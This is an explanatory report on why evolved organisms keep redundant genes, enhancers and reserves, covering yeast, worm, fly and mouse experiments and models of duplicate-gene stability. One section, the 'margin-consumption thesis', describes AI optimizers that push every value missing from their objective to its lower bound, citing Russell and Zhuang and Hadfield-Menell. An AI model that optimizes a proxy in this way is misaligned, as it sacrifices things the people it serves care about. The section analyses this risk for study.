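# Why evolved organisms keep redundancy although selection favors efficiency

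## What redundancy and efficiency mean, and why spare margin is a puzzle

Slack, in biology, is any capacity, stock or part that an organism carries beyond what its present conditions use. Cells carry second copies of genes. Bacteria carry protein-building machines called ribosomes that sit idle much of the time. Some desert plants leave some of their seeds dormant in the soil in a year when all of them could have sprouted, and a resting animal's heart works far below its limit. All of this slack uses resources. A cell has to copy the extra DNA at every division and build the extra machinery out of scarce material, and an animal has to feed the extra tissue. A competitor without the slack could put those resources into growth and offspring, so natural selection ought to favor that competitor.

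Yet spare parts are common. One way to look for them is to delete genes one at a time and see whether the organism survives. *Evolution of ribonuclease H genes in prokaryotes* reports that only about 300 of some 4,000 genes are indispensable in the bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Bacillus subtilis*. *Spurious transcription factor binding* cites a similar finding for metabolism in *E. coli* and yeast. Up to about 45% of the metabolic reactions can be removed, one at a time, without significantly affecting any component the cell needs for growth. This held under several kinds of nutrition.

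These figures overstate the amount of real backup. A gene may be dispensable in a warm flask of sugar because another gene does the same job, or because the job isn't needed there. Deleting one gene can't distinguish these cases, but deleting two can help. *Predictive Models of Genetic Redundancy in Arabidopsis thaliana* describes the practical sign of genetic redundancy as a single deletion that does little or no visible harm and a double deletion that does more. *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports experiments that silenced both members of duplicate gene pairs in roundworms. Among pairs that correspond to a single yeast or fly gene, 11% showed this pattern. That is much lower than the earlier figures, though it may be an undercount because the technique often silences a gene only partly. The more surprising result was that the redundancy can last for more than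 80 million years.

Biologists have not settled why organisms keep redundancy when selection favors efficiency. The moss *Physcomitrium patens* has four nearly identical copies of one signaling gene, and plants that lack one of the four develop almost normally. Some redundancy like this seems to be stable over evolutionary time, but *Essential developmental processes in Physcomitrium patens require distinct levels of total activity* says its selective advantage "is not fully understood".

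### The forms of slack

People often use "redundancy" for all of the above. Distinguishing the forms is useful because a reserve that protects against one problem may be useless against another.

Redundancy in the strict sense means having two or more similar parts that can do the same job, so that losing one does little harm. An appendix to *Degeneracy* gives the example of the human heart's pacemaker cells. Many cells do the same job of generating the beat, and the heart does not depend on any one of them. This redundancy protects against the failure of individual parts, but it protects poorly against anything that damages them all together, because similar parts tend to have similar weaknesses. A poison that stops one pacemaker cell will probably stop its neighbors.

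In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different parts do the same job under some conditions and different jobs under others. The standard example, given in *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2009), is the breakdown of glucose. Cells can use either glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway, and each can replace the other if necessary, although their total effects differ. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat with twin engines, which has redundancy, to a boat with sails and oars, which has degeneracy. Bad fuel stops both engines, but the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails. Degeneracy therefore protects against changed conditions as well as broken parts.

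Degenerate parts each do work of their own, so the organism would keep them anyway and gets the backup as a by-product, whereas a pure duplicate does nothing extra until the other copy fails. Whitacre also claims that partial overlaps let a system shift spare capacity from one task to another that is short of it. In simulations he reports, systems of redundant proteins withstood mutation well but could reach few new forms, while systems of degenerate proteins with the same total of functions did well on both counts. These are simple models in what he calls an opinion paper, so they show that such benefits are possible but don't measure how often real cells get them.

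Bet-hedging is a strategy that lowers average reproductive success in exchange for less variation between good and bad times. The usual example is a desert plant that keeps some of its seeds dormant in the soil. In a wet year it leaves fewer offspring than a neighbor whose seeds all sprouted, but if drought follows a false first rain, it still has seeds while the neighbor may have none. The slack lies in the different fates of the offspring rather than in any single body, and it doesn't compensate for a broken part. Bet-hedging protects against unpredictable years. If the plant had a reliable cue for the coming drought, it could wait and would not need to hedge.

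Finally, reserve capacity is what an organ, cell or store could supply beyond current demand. A heart at rest pumps a fraction of the blood it pumps in a sprint. Reserve capacity protects against sudden demand, and an organ can have plenty of it without having a duplicate. The forms overlap in practice. A second kidney provides redundancy if disease destroys the first, and reserve capacity on an ordinary day, when both kidneys work below their limits.

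### Fitness, selection and drift

In this report, fitness is the rate at which a genotype (an organism's particular set of gene variants) multiplies relative to its competitors. A genotype can therefore grow in number and still have low fitness if its competitors multiply faster. New genotypes arise by mutation, a random change in DNA that may alter one letter, delete a stretch or duplicate a whole gene. Selection occurs whenever genotypes differ in fitness, because the one that multiplies faster makes up a growing share of the population.

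Small disadvantages compound quickly under selection. Suppose a spare gene causes its carriers to leave 1% fewer offspring per generation than non-carriers, and the two groups start in equal numbers. After 500 generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is 0.99^500, or about one to 150. A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through 500 generations in ten or eleven days.

Selection cannot reliably remove a gene that reduces fitness only very slightly, because luck also affects which individuals leave offspring. The resulting random change in gene frequencies is called genetic drift, and it is stronger in small populations. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection when a fitness difference is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift (usually well below the headcount). For example,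 a spare gene might reduce fitness by one part in a million. In a population of effective size 100 million, that reduction is a hundred times the threshold, and selection will remove the gene. In a population of effective size 10,000, it is only a hundredth of the threshold, so the gene's fate is a matter of chance. Some slack may therefore exist only because it reduces fitness too little for selection to remove it, and this is more likely in small populations.

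A low burden on the organism can't fully explain why spare parts persist, because mutation degrades them even when they impose no burden. If two genes do the same job, a mutation that disables one does no harm while the other works. Selection doesn't remove the damaged copy, and drift eventually spreads a broken version through the population. If disabling mutations hit one copy in a million per generation, a round number for illustration, a spare that selection doesn't protect should last about a million generations. Such reasoning underlies the theoretical prediction that backup by duplicate genes is unstable in evolution, which *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* (Li, Yuan and Zhang, 2010) compares with the evidence from yeast.

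The old duplicates in the roundworm passed that mark long ago, since even one generation a year would make 80 million generations. So selection has been removing the broken copies. At least some of the time, worms that lost the second copy must have left fewer offspring than worms that kept it, either because the backup was useful or because the second copy also had a function of its own.

### Efficiency in one environment and fitness over many

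An efficient machine gets the most output from a given input under stated operating conditions, so efficiency in this sense is defined for one environment. The long-term fitness of a lineage (a line of descent) depends on all the environments it passes through, so a trait that makes organisms more efficient in one environment can reduce their lineage's long-term fitness.

Return to the spare gene that costs 1% per generation, and suppose now that it lets its carriers survive a rare heat wave that kills nine in ten of the others. If the heat wave comes every 200 generations, the carriers' relative numbers shrink to 0.99^200, about 0.13, during the calm. Then the non-carriers fall to a tenth, and over the whole cycle the carriers come out about a third ahead. If the heat wave comes every 300 generations, the carriers shrink to 0.05 before it arrives, and they end the cycle with about half the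 relative numbers they began with. The break-even point is near 229 generations. The gene, its cost and its benefit are the same in both cases, and only the frequency of the bad event has changed. (The general measure for such sums is the long-run growth rate, the geometric mean of the growth factors over time.)

An observer who watched this population for 100 generations would see what looked like a useless gene being lost. This is a problem for the laboratory evidence. The discussion in *Shadow Enhancers Are Pervasive Features of Developmental Regulatory Networks* makes the point for enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control where and when a gene is active. Two enhancers that appear redundant in normal conditions may both be necessary in more extreme ones.

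Selection also cannot favor a trait for its future benefits. Between heat waves the carriers become relatively rarer every generation, and the next heat wave cannot help them if they have already died out. If the reserve lowers fitness by 1% and heat waves come every 10,000 generations, the carriers' relative numbers would shrink by a factor of more than 10^43 between heat waves, and no population is large enough for any carrier to be left. A reserve against very rare events therefore has to lower fitness very little or be useful between those events.

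*Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution* (Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal, 2011) hypothesizes that highly variable environments require very robust organisms, while selection should favor robustness only weakly in predictable ones. Biologists can test this by checking whether lineages that move to more predictable environments lose some of their redundancy.

### The margin-consumption thesis

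The expectation that slack will disappear has a more general form than the biological one. It comes from the study of optimization and has become a standing concern about artificial intelligence. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge.org, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimizing a function of many variables, when the objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell regards incomplete objectives as the normal case, and in *If We Succeed* (2022) he argued that once AI systems leave the laboratory, there is very little chance that people can specify the systems' objectives completely and correctly.

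The slightly broader claim that matters for organisms is that a capable optimizer uses up every margin its objective does not protect. It has no settled name, so we can call it the "margin-consumption thesis."

In a simple example, a manager divides ten units of a resource between output and reserve, starting with seven for output and three in reserve. Her pay depends only on output. Each unit she moves out of the reserve raises her pay, so she moves all three. She does this even if she has nothing against reserves, because the reserve draws on the same budget as output and earns her nothing. If a regulation requires a reserve of at least two units, she keeps exactly two.

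Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. Their model describes the state of the world as a list of L attributes, and a person prefers more of each. The attributes compete for resources under a constraint that tightens as any of them increases, and each has a lower bound. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that increases with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. The proof uses the manager's reasoning. If a missing attribute were above its bound, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

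Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this is unsurprising and need not be bad. The manager's three idle units may have been waste. Their second theorem concerns cases where optimization leaves the person worse off without limit. For this to happen, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any given standard (in the theorem, the set of feasible states at or above each level of utility must be compact). Some missing attribute must also be able to fall low enough. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. As an illustration, they model a system that recommends content. It optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality, but its designer also cares about the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. As optimization continues, the designer's total utility rises, levels off and then falls.

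The result assumes that the robot carries its optimization through to the end and that the objective stays fixed. The losses no longer follow if the person can revise the objective along the way or if the robot has to hold the missing attributes constant. The model also has no breakdowns or bad years. Its constraint never changes, so a reserve can never protect output later, and nothing about the reserve feeds back into the score.

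The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that Russell's remark is not obviously true in general. The remark is likely to hold when an optimizer pushes the variables in its objective to unusual values, but it may fail when those variables only need to reach ordinary ones. If the manager had to deliver exactly seven units, for example, she could leave the reserve alone.

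Natural selection looks like a counterexample to the thesis. It has favored faster multiplication for more than three billion years, and a spare gene or an idle ribosome does not in itself add to fitness, yet organisms carry both. Whether this counts against the thesis depends on what each reserve does for its carriers and how strongly selection acts against it, which have to be determined by experiment.

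## Yeast: duplicated genes that back each other up

Biologists have tested spare genes most thoroughly in baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. An international group of 16 laboratories spent three years deleting the yeast's genes one at a time. *From beer to breadboards*, a review of yeast research, describes how they replaced each gene with a gene for drug resistance and put a 20-letter DNA barcode unique to that strain on either side of it. A researcher can grow thousands of deletion strains together in one flask and measure how common each barcode is at intervals to see which strains are growing more slowly than the rest.

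Most of the deletions did not kill the cell. Only 1,033 genes, a little under a fifth of the total, are essential in the standard laboratory strain, according to another review, *From sequence to function*. In rich medium, a warm broth with plenty of sugar and other nutrients, a yeast cell can lose any one of the remaining genes and keep dividing.

A deletion that seems harmless in the laboratory may still reduce fitness. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, regarded relative growth rates above 0.98 as strongly affected by measurement noise. A deletion that slows growth by 1% can therefore go undetected, although a disadvantage of that size compounds quickly under selection. Selection may preserve some "dispensable" genes whose effects are too small to measure.

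When losing a gene really is harmless, the cell may not need that gene under laboratory conditions. If it does need the gene's product, either a second copy of the gene supplies it or the cell makes it by a different chemical route.

### Genes that the broth does not need

*Metabolic network analysis of the causes and evolution of enzyme dispensability* (Papp, Pal and Hurst, 2004) compared these explanations using a computer model of yeast metabolism. Such a model lists the chemical reactions a cell can carry out and calculates how well the cell could build new cell material from given nutrients. Researchers simulate deleting a gene by removing the reactions that depend on it. The model correctly predicted the effect of deletion for 88% of the genes studied. Researchers can also rerun such a model with other nutrients, which is much quicker than growing every strain on every diet.

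By their estimate, 37–68% of the dispensable genes matter under conditions that laboratories had not yet tested. Duplicates compensate for the loss of another 15–28%, and alternative reactions for only 4–17%. The ranges are wide, and they cover only metabolism, so the proportions might differ for genes involved in signaling or cell division. Still, untested conditions explain more of the dispensable genes than either kind of backup does, even if we take the lowest estimate for the conditions and the highest for the backup.

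A gene for digesting a sugar missing from the broth is unused but not redundant, because no other gene does its job. More than half of the genes that were unimportant in rich nutrients would be important under other conditions that Papp and colleagues identified. These genes also occur in fewer species than other genes do, as expected if lineages that never encounter the conditions where a gene matters eventually lose it.

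Experiments support the same conclusion. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) reports 1,144 trials in which researchers grew the deletion strains under chemical or environmental stress. 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one trial. With that many trials, a strain may appear to grow poorly in one of them by chance, so the figure depends heavily on how strict the threshold was. Wild yeast may also never have encountered some of the chemicals, in which case a gene's usefulness against them can't explain why it survived. The result is still compatible with backup, because a duplicate that does most of a gene's work may not do all of it under stress.

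Separate pathways can also back each other up. Tischler, Lehner and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans*, checked their method on a well-known example in roundworms. Two pathways guide the development of the worm's vulva. A worm with a broken gene in one pathway develops normally, but a worm with a broken gene in each grows extra vulvas. The genes involved need not be copies of each other, so a search for duplicates would miss this sort of backup.

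### What happens when both copies go

Deleting a single gene usually harms yeast less if the gene has a duplicate, which hints that duplicates back each other up. But Li and colleagues mention another possible explanation. Less important genes may be more likely to get duplicated, and losing one of them would do little harm even if it had no duplicate. Researchers have to delete both copies to separate the two explanations.

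Dean and colleagues tested 201 pairs of duplicated yeast genes. They chose genes with exactly one duplicate, so that no third copy could confuse the result. For each pair, they crossed two strains that each lacked one of the genes, picked out offspring that lacked both, and measured how fast those offspring grew in rich medium.

Two genes are redundant here when W_AB < W_A × W_B, where W is a strain's growth rate relative to normal yeast and the subscripts show which genes were deleted. The effects of deleting two unrelated genes should multiply, so if deleting gene A gives W = 0.9 and deleting gene B also gives 0.9, deleting both should give about 0.81. If the double deletion gives significantly less, say 0.5, each gene must have been covering for part of the other's loss.

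By this test 69 of the 201 pairs, or 34%, were redundant. In 49 of these (24% of all pairs) the cell survived the loss of either gene alone but died without both. As a control, the researchers deleted 90 pairs of unrelated genes, chosen so that their single deletions did about as much harm as those of the duplicates. Two of these pairs fell below expectation, about as many as chance would produce, and none of the double deletions was lethal.

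The 34% is probably somewhat high. Dean and colleagues left out 32 pairs in which deleting one copy kills the cell, so the other copy clearly can't replace it. If we count these pairs as having no backup, the share falls to 30%. Among the pairs they did count, 83% of those that encode parts of the ribosome were redundant, compared with 24% of the rest.

Most of the overlap is partial. Dean and colleagues measured it with the ratio R = (W_A × W_B − W_AB) / (1 − W_AB), which is 0 when the two genes share nothing that matters for growth and 1 when they share everything. In the example above, R is 0.31/0.5, or 0.62. They could calculate R reliably for 30 pairs whose double deletion harmed the cell without killing it. Half of these pairs had an R above 0.29, and about a quarter had one above 0.69.

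Two genes might get such scores just because they do related work in the cell. To test this, Dean and colleagues looked at 318 pairs of genes that help yeast survive a DNA-damaging chemical. When the yeast grew without the chemical, 17% of these pairs scored above 0.29 and only 3% above 0.69. So related work produces some overlap, but much less than common ancestry does. The rest of the overlap between duplicates most likely exists because both copies still do part of what the original gene did.

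Li and colleagues studied more pairs, 494 in all, leaving out the ribosomal genes. Most of their data came from a large survey that had crossed about 2,000 deletion strains with strains lacking other genes. They separated the pairs by origin. About 100 million years ago an ancestor of baker's yeast doubled its whole genome, and some of those duplicates survive. Other pairs come from smaller duplications of one or two genes. Backup appeared in 39.5% of the pairs from the genome doubling and 18.4% of the pairs from small duplications, compared with about 7% of random pairs. The corresponding figures from Dean and colleagues are 26% and 18%, but their sample was too small to show whether the two origins differ. The studies used different assays, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight, but both found far more backup among duplicates than among unrelated genes.

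These percentages cover only pairs that still exist. Most duplicates disappear early, so the share of all duplications that led to a lasting backup must be much smaller.

Li and colleagues also asked how backup changes as gene pairs age. DNA changes that leave a gene's protein unaltered give a rough estimate of age, because selection has little effect on them and they build up with time. Among the youngest pairs from small duplications that still had backup, the backup was weaker in older pairs, though this trend rests on only ten pairs. Of the 195 oldest pairs, 32 still had backup. The researchers conclude that backup is usually temporary, but that selection has stabilized it in a minority of cases.

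The roundworm evidence supports the second half of that conclusion. Tischler and colleagues found 16 redundant pairs among the 143 they tested, and 14 of the 16 had duplicated before the worm's lineage split from that of a related species, 80 to 110 million years ago. They cite a typical half-life for duplicate genes of about four million years. At that rate, only about one pair in a million would remain after 80 million years, or 20 half-lives. The old pairs could have survived simply because there were many duplicates to begin with. But the proteins in the redundant pairs had also changed less than those in the other pairs, with no sign that the redundant pairs were younger, so something had kept the copies similar.

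Among worm pairs whose single yeast counterpart is essential, 28% were redundant, compared with 9% where yeast can survive without the gene. Each figure is based on only five redundant pairs, but the difference suggests that both worm copies had kept the ancestral gene's function. Tischler and colleagues also estimated that their method detects only about half of such pairs. If so, the real share of redundant worm pairs is closer to a fifth than to the 11% they observed, and not far from the yeast figures.

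### Why pure backup is unstable

Most duplicated genes eventually stop backing each other up, but a few continue for a very long time. A short calculation shows why most stop and what would have to be different for the few that continue.

Suppose a population of cells reproduces asexually, so that each offspring inherits its parent's genes apart from new mutations. Every cell needs at least one working copy of some gene. A second copy adds nothing as long as the first works, and it costs nothing either. Let u be the chance per generation that a mutation disables a given copy. A cell with two working copies passes on both intact with probability (1−u)². A cell with one working copy passes it on with probability 1−u. Each generation, then, the two-copy cells shrink relative to the one-copy cells by a factor of

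(1−u)² / (1−u) = 1−u.

In addition, every two-copy cell line that loses a copy joins the one-copy cells. The one-copy cells take over.

A backup copy protects its carriers, but mutation removes the backup faster than this protection can preserve it. A one-copy cell loses a fraction u of its offspring to fatal mutations, whereas a two-copy cell loses only u², which is negligible. However, about 2u of the two-copy cell's offspring are healthy but inherit just one working copy, so they have no backup. The two-copy state therefore gains u per generation from protection and loses 2u to mutation, so it becomes rarer. A higher or lower mutation rate changes only the speed of this decline, because it changes both numbers in the same proportion.

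If all the cells start with two working copies, the share that still has both after t generations is about 1/(2e^(ut) − 1), where u is the mutation rate. With a mutation rate of one in a million, half of the cells have lost a copy after about 400,000 generations, and only 1% still have both after 3.9 million. Even at one division a week, yeast would have gone through about five billion generations since its genome doubled. Any disadvantage to carrying the second gene would speed up the loss.

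### When a second copy can last

The calculation assumes that the copies are equally good, do only this one job, and fail only through mutation. *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* (Krakauer and Nowak, 1999) reviews what happens when these assumptions change, drawing largely on a 1997 model by Nowak and three colleagues. Almost all the cases in which redundancy is stable require some asymmetry between the copies.

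If the copies are equally good but one mutates more often, selection eliminates that one. If they are equally good and mutate equally often, drift eventually silences one of them. Both can last if the copy that does the job less well also mutates less often, but this depends on sexual reproduction. In the asexual population above, cells with only the better gene would still outgrow cells with both. In a sexual population, frequent mutation keeps producing broken versions of the better gene, and reproduction repeatedly combines them with the second gene. Selection can preserve the second gene because it is the only working copy in those individuals.

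A backup gene can also persist because it has another job. Suppose gene B has its own task and can also do gene A's, though less well. Selection keeps B for its own task, and the overlap lasts if mutations destroy B's ability to do A's task less often than they destroy A itself.

The case that bears most directly on reserves involves failures within a single lifetime. A gene can be intact and still fail to deliver its product, because development goes wrong or because too little of the product happens to be made. Let d be the chance that this happens to one copy during a lifetime, independently of the other. A one-copy cell now dies with probability d, and a two-copy cell with probability d². If we put these into the earlier calculation, the relative numbers of two-copy cells change each generation by a factor of

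(1−u)² (1−d²) / [(1−u)(1−d)] = (1−u)(1+d).

This is greater than 1 when d is greater than u (apart from a negligible correction), so the two-copy cells now win if a copy fails in use more often than mutation destroys it. Krakauer and Nowak give the same condition for two genes with different rates, where each gene must mutate less often than the other fails.

The rule extends to more copies. An extra copy helps only if all the others fail at once, so each one is worth much less than the last. Selection can preserve n copies when n < 1 + ln u / ln d, where u is the mutation rate and d is the failure rate, so the number that lasts depends on how often the organism needs a backup. If the mutation rate is one in a million and the failure rate is one in a thousand, the second copy saves one cell in a thousand and breaks once in a million generations, so selection keeps it. A third copy would save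 about one more cell in a million, which is no more than the rate at which it breaks, so selection can't keep it.

This condition is easy to meet in theory. Whether real duplicates meet it depends on how often genes fail in living cells, which the double-deletion experiments do not measure. Dean and colleagues mention one plausible source of failure: random fluctuations in how much product a gene makes, which a second gene could smooth out.

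Redundancy also depends on population size. Krakauer and Nowak describe a model by the biologist Andreas Wagner in which the overlap between two genes can grow or shrink gradually. Overlap increases only when the effective population size times the mutation rate, u, is greater than one, and it does so at a reasonable pace only when the product is much greater than one. This follows from the rule of thumb for drift, because protection against mutation gives an advantage of only about u, and drift outweighs an advantage that small unless the population is large.

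### A test with a fluorescent protein

In his 1970 book *Evolution by Gene Duplication*, Susumu Ohno argued that a spare copy of a gene escapes selection because the original still does its job. The copy can collect mutations that would otherwise have been fatal, and may eventually become a gene with a new function. Critics object that harmful mutations are far more common than useful ones, so the copy will usually stop working long before it gains a new function.

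Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, tested this in the bacterium *E. coli*. They placed a gene for a protein that glows blue and green on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. Some plasmids had two working copies of the gene, while others had one working copy and one disabled copy, which kept all the plasmids the same size. In each of five rounds, the researchers mutated the genes, put them into fresh bacteria and kept the brightest cells. They kept the top 60% at first, but only the top 0.01% from the third round on. They ran the experiment under several selection rules, and the results below come from selection for green.

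The spare copy helped protect the bacteria from losing their glow. After the first round of mutation, and before any selection, 73.7% of the one-copy variants had lost their glow, compared with 59% of the two-copy variants. The 59% is close to the 55% expected if mutation disables each copy independently about 74% of the time (0.74² ≈ 0.55). In the second round, 36% of the two-copy variants still glowed after mutation, twice the share of the one-copy variants.

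But the spare copies broke quickly. After one round, 38% of the cells in the two-copy populations had an inactive copy, and after four rounds 81% did. From the third round on, the two-copy populations were no longer measurably more robust than the others. They had accumulated more genetic variety early on, and some useful combinations of mutations appeared in them sooner. But their glow did not improve faster once the researchers corrected for the extra brightness that two copies gave them at the start. The results support Ohno's ideas about protection and variety, but provide no evidence that the spare copy sped up the evolution of a better protein.

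The losses are more striking because the second copy also made cells brighter, and the researchers were selecting for brightness. Cells with two working copies initially glowed about 1.5 times as brightly as cells with one. But single mutations that improved the protein raised the glow by more than the second copy did, so a cell with one excellent copy could outperform a cell with two ordinary ones.

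The experiment is good evidence that backup decays when nothing maintains it, but it can't show whether occasional failures would preserve a second copy at natural mutation rates. Its mutation rate was extremely high, at about two amino-acid changes per gene in every round. In the notation above, u was about 0.74 rather than one in a million. A second copy would have lasted as insurance only if a copy failed in use about three times out of four, so theory predicts that the spares should disappear here. Mihajlovic and colleagues warn that the high mutation rate and intense selection may make evolution take a different course than in the wild.

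### Dosage and divided jobs

The yeast pairs that have lasted 100 million years may owe little to insurance. A second copy may be useful simply because two genes make more product than one. Biologists call this a dosage effect, and it solves the problem of decay, because a cell that loses either copy suffers immediately. (The many copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA are an obvious example.)

Dosage probably explains why so many of the ribosomal pairs in yeast are redundant. Ribosomes consist of many proteins in fixed proportions. After the whole genome doubled, the ribosomal genes were still in balance, and losing any one of them would have upset that balance. Dean and colleagues point out that 92.4% of the duplicated ribosomal genes date from that event. Yeast can also carry two sets of chromosomes, so researchers can remove a gene from one set and see whether half the usual dose is enough.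 Half is too little for 51.1% of the duplicated ribosomal genes but for only 1.2% of the other duplicated genes, so the need for exact proportions can't account for most of the backup among the other genes.

Other genes may still benefit from higher output without needing exact proportions. Papp and colleagues tested this explanation against the insurance explanation for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. If cells kept duplicates as insurance, duplicates should be more common for reactions the cell can't live without. They found no such excess, and high demand for the reaction explained the duplicates better. This is fairly strong evidence against insurance as the usual reason for keeping duplicate enzymes, but it comes from a model of metabolism and doesn't cover the signaling proteins and gene regulators among the redundant worm pairs.

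Two copies can also survive by dividing the original gene's work, which is called subfunctionalization. Suppose the ancestral gene had three control switches, each turning it on in a different tissue. After duplication, one copy loses one switch and the other loses a different one. The organism now needs both copies, and they still overlap because both have the third switch. Krakauer and Nowak note that this overlap can last a long time, because a short switch is a small target for mutation. It can't last forever on that basis alone, because one copy could eventually lose the shared switch too.

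Dean and colleagues suggest that in some duplicated genes, both copies may need the old function to perform their separate ones. Any mutation that removed the shared function would then ruin the whole gene. A broken copy may also be worse than no copy, for instance when a faulty protein takes up a place in a larger structure and stops it from working. Selection in the wild would then remove the faulty versions, even though a laboratory that deleted the entire gene would see no harm.

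Dean and colleagues found little sign in rich medium that the old pairs had also taken on new work. They compared the double deletions with single deletions of 305 genes that had no duplicate in baker's yeast but did have one in at least one related species. The two kinds of deletion did about equal harm, so the two copies together seem to contribute roughly what one gene did before. This holds only for the conditions tested, and duplicated genes are often involved in responses to stress, so some may have a second function that the experiment could not detect.

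Li and colleagues describe two genes, *STV1* and *VPH1*, that show how a division of labor can preserve backup. Each codes for part of a pump that moves protons across membranes inside the cell. The *VPH1* version works in the vacuole, the yeast's storage compartment, and the *STV1* version works in other compartments that sort and transport proteins. A cell without *VPH1* grows somewhat poorly. When researchers made such cells produce extra *STV1* protein, some of it moved to the vacuole and growth recovered. Selection preserves each gene even when the other is working, because each compartment needs its pump. As long as the two pumps work in much the same way, either can partly replace the other, even if no ancestor of today's yeast ever survived because of this backup.

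## Fruit flies: different stretches of DNA that do the same job

Yeast keeps both of its proton pumps because each works in a different compartment, and their ability to back each other up is a side effect. Biologists have found a similar arrangement in the fruit fly DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

Nearly all the cells of a fly carry the same genes, but each kind of cell uses only some of them. Much of this difference is due to enhancers, stretches of DNA that control genes. Enhancers are 50 to 1,500 letters long, according to *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation*. Proteins called transcription factors attach to them, and when the right factors are present in a cell, an enhancer switches on its gene, which may be far away on the same chromosome.

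Many genes in the early fly embryo have an extra enhancer, separate from the familiar one and built differently, that switches the gene on in much the same cells. Biologists, who used to think that each of a gene's enhancers switched it on in a different part of the body, called the extra one a "shadow enhancer". According to *Enhancer additivity and non-additivity are determined by enhancer strength*, as many as half of the several hundred genes that lay out the fly's body have one. *Ciona Brachyury proximal and distal enhancers have different FGF dose-response relationships* notes that biologists now use the term for any set of enhancers with nearly the same effect, although the name suggests a main enhancer and a spare.

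### Missing hairs at extreme temperatures

A fly larva has rows of tiny hairs, and the gene *shavenbaby* directs their growth. Biologists knew of three enhancers near this gene. In *Phenotypic robustness conferred by apparently redundant transcriptional enhancers*, Frankel, Davis and colleagues (2010) found two more, called Z and DG2, farther away. Both switched the gene on in cells where the other three already did.

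The researchers deleted a 32,000-letter stretch of DNA containing Z and DG2. They raised embryos at 25 °C, which is ideal for flies, and at 17 °C and 32 °C, which are near the limits of survival. Then they counted the fine hairs in one region of ten larvae from each group.

At 25 °C the larvae without the two enhancers had only slightly fewer hairs than normal and somewhat smaller bristles on their sides. At the two extreme temperatures they were missing many hairs. Larvae with intact DNA had about the same number of hairs at all three temperatures.

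Such a large deletion might have removed something else that mattered. To check, Frankel and colleagues gave the larvae an extra copy of *shavenbaby* controlled by Z, on a different chromosome. This fully restored the hairs on the side of the body, where Z is strongly active, but had little or no effect higher up, where Z is weak. So the loss of Z explains the missing hairs on the side. Because Z worked from another chromosome, it probably helps just by raising the gene's output, without any special contact with the other enhancers.

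The two enhancers also protect against a fault in a different gene. The researchers bred larvae with only one working copy of *wingless*, a gene needed for normal hairs. At 25 °C this did little harm to larvae with all five *shavenbaby* enhancers, but larvae without Z and DG2 lost many hairs.

These experiments counted hairs and did not measure survival or offspring. A closely related species, *Drosophila sechellia*, has lost these fine hairs, so a fly can evidently live without them. In that species, Z and DG2 are only weakly active and the other three enhancers have also lost part of their function, so the backup evidently did not outlast the hairs.

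The gene *snail* affects survival more directly, because an embryo needs it to fold its cells into layers. Perry, Boettiger and colleagues (2010), in *Shadow Enhancers Foster Robustness of Drosophila Gastrulation*, removed the enhancer nearest to *snail* and left its shadow enhancer in place. At normal temperatures the shadow enhancer was enough for the embryos to fold properly. At higher temperatures *snail* sometimes failed to switch on, and the folding went wrong. Similar defects appeared at normal temperatures when the embryos had less Dorsal, a transcription factor that activates *snail*.

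### Mice without limb enhancers

Mammals have the same kind of overlap. In *Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development*, Osterwalder, Barozzi and colleagues (2018) deleted, one at a time, ten enhancers that are active in the limbs of mouse embryos. Each enhancer lies near a gene whose loss can cause limb defects, which range from extra digits to missing limbs. None of the deletions visibly changed the limb bones, and in nine of the ten cases the activity of the nearby gene didn't change significantly either.

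Osterwalder and colleagues then deleted three pairs of enhancers, each pair controlling one gene. Two of the three double deletions caused defects. Mice that lacked both enhancers of the gene *Gli3* grew an extra digit on each forelimb, and mice that lacked both enhancers of *Shox2* had less hardened bone in the thigh. The third pair may have had further backup, since the researchers estimate that 1,058 mouse genes have five or more enhancers active in the same tissue. They got this count by matching gene activity to chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, so the overlaps are likely but untested.

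Losing a single enhancer did matter in mice with only one working copy of *Gli3*. These mice already have a thumb that is split at the tip. When the working copy lacked one of its enhancers, they grew an extra thumb-like digit. When it lacked both, they grew several extra digits, about as many as mice with no *Gli3*.

A threshold would explain these results. Suppose two enhancers each contribute 50 units of gene activity and normal development needs 40. Deleting one leaves 50, so the animal looks normal. Now suppose heat, or the loss of one copy of the gene, halves all output. An animal with both enhancers still has 50 units, but one with a single enhancer has 25 and develops abnormally. *Spurious transcription factor binding* proposes that gene control generally works this way, with each binding site adding a dose and redundancy appearing wherever the total exceeds what the cell needs.

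In mice, two enhancers switch on *Pomc*, a gene that helps control body weight, in the same brain cells. *Partially Redundant Enhancers Cooperatively Maintain Mammalian Pomc Expression* reports that in adults one enhancer supplies about 80% of the gene's activity and the other about 20%. Mice without the stronger enhancer become mildly obese, mice without the weaker one keep a normal weight, and mice without either become extremely obese early in life. In young embryos, however, losing either enhancer reduces the gene's activity to a very low level, so embryos rely on the weaker enhancer even though it looks dispensable in adults.

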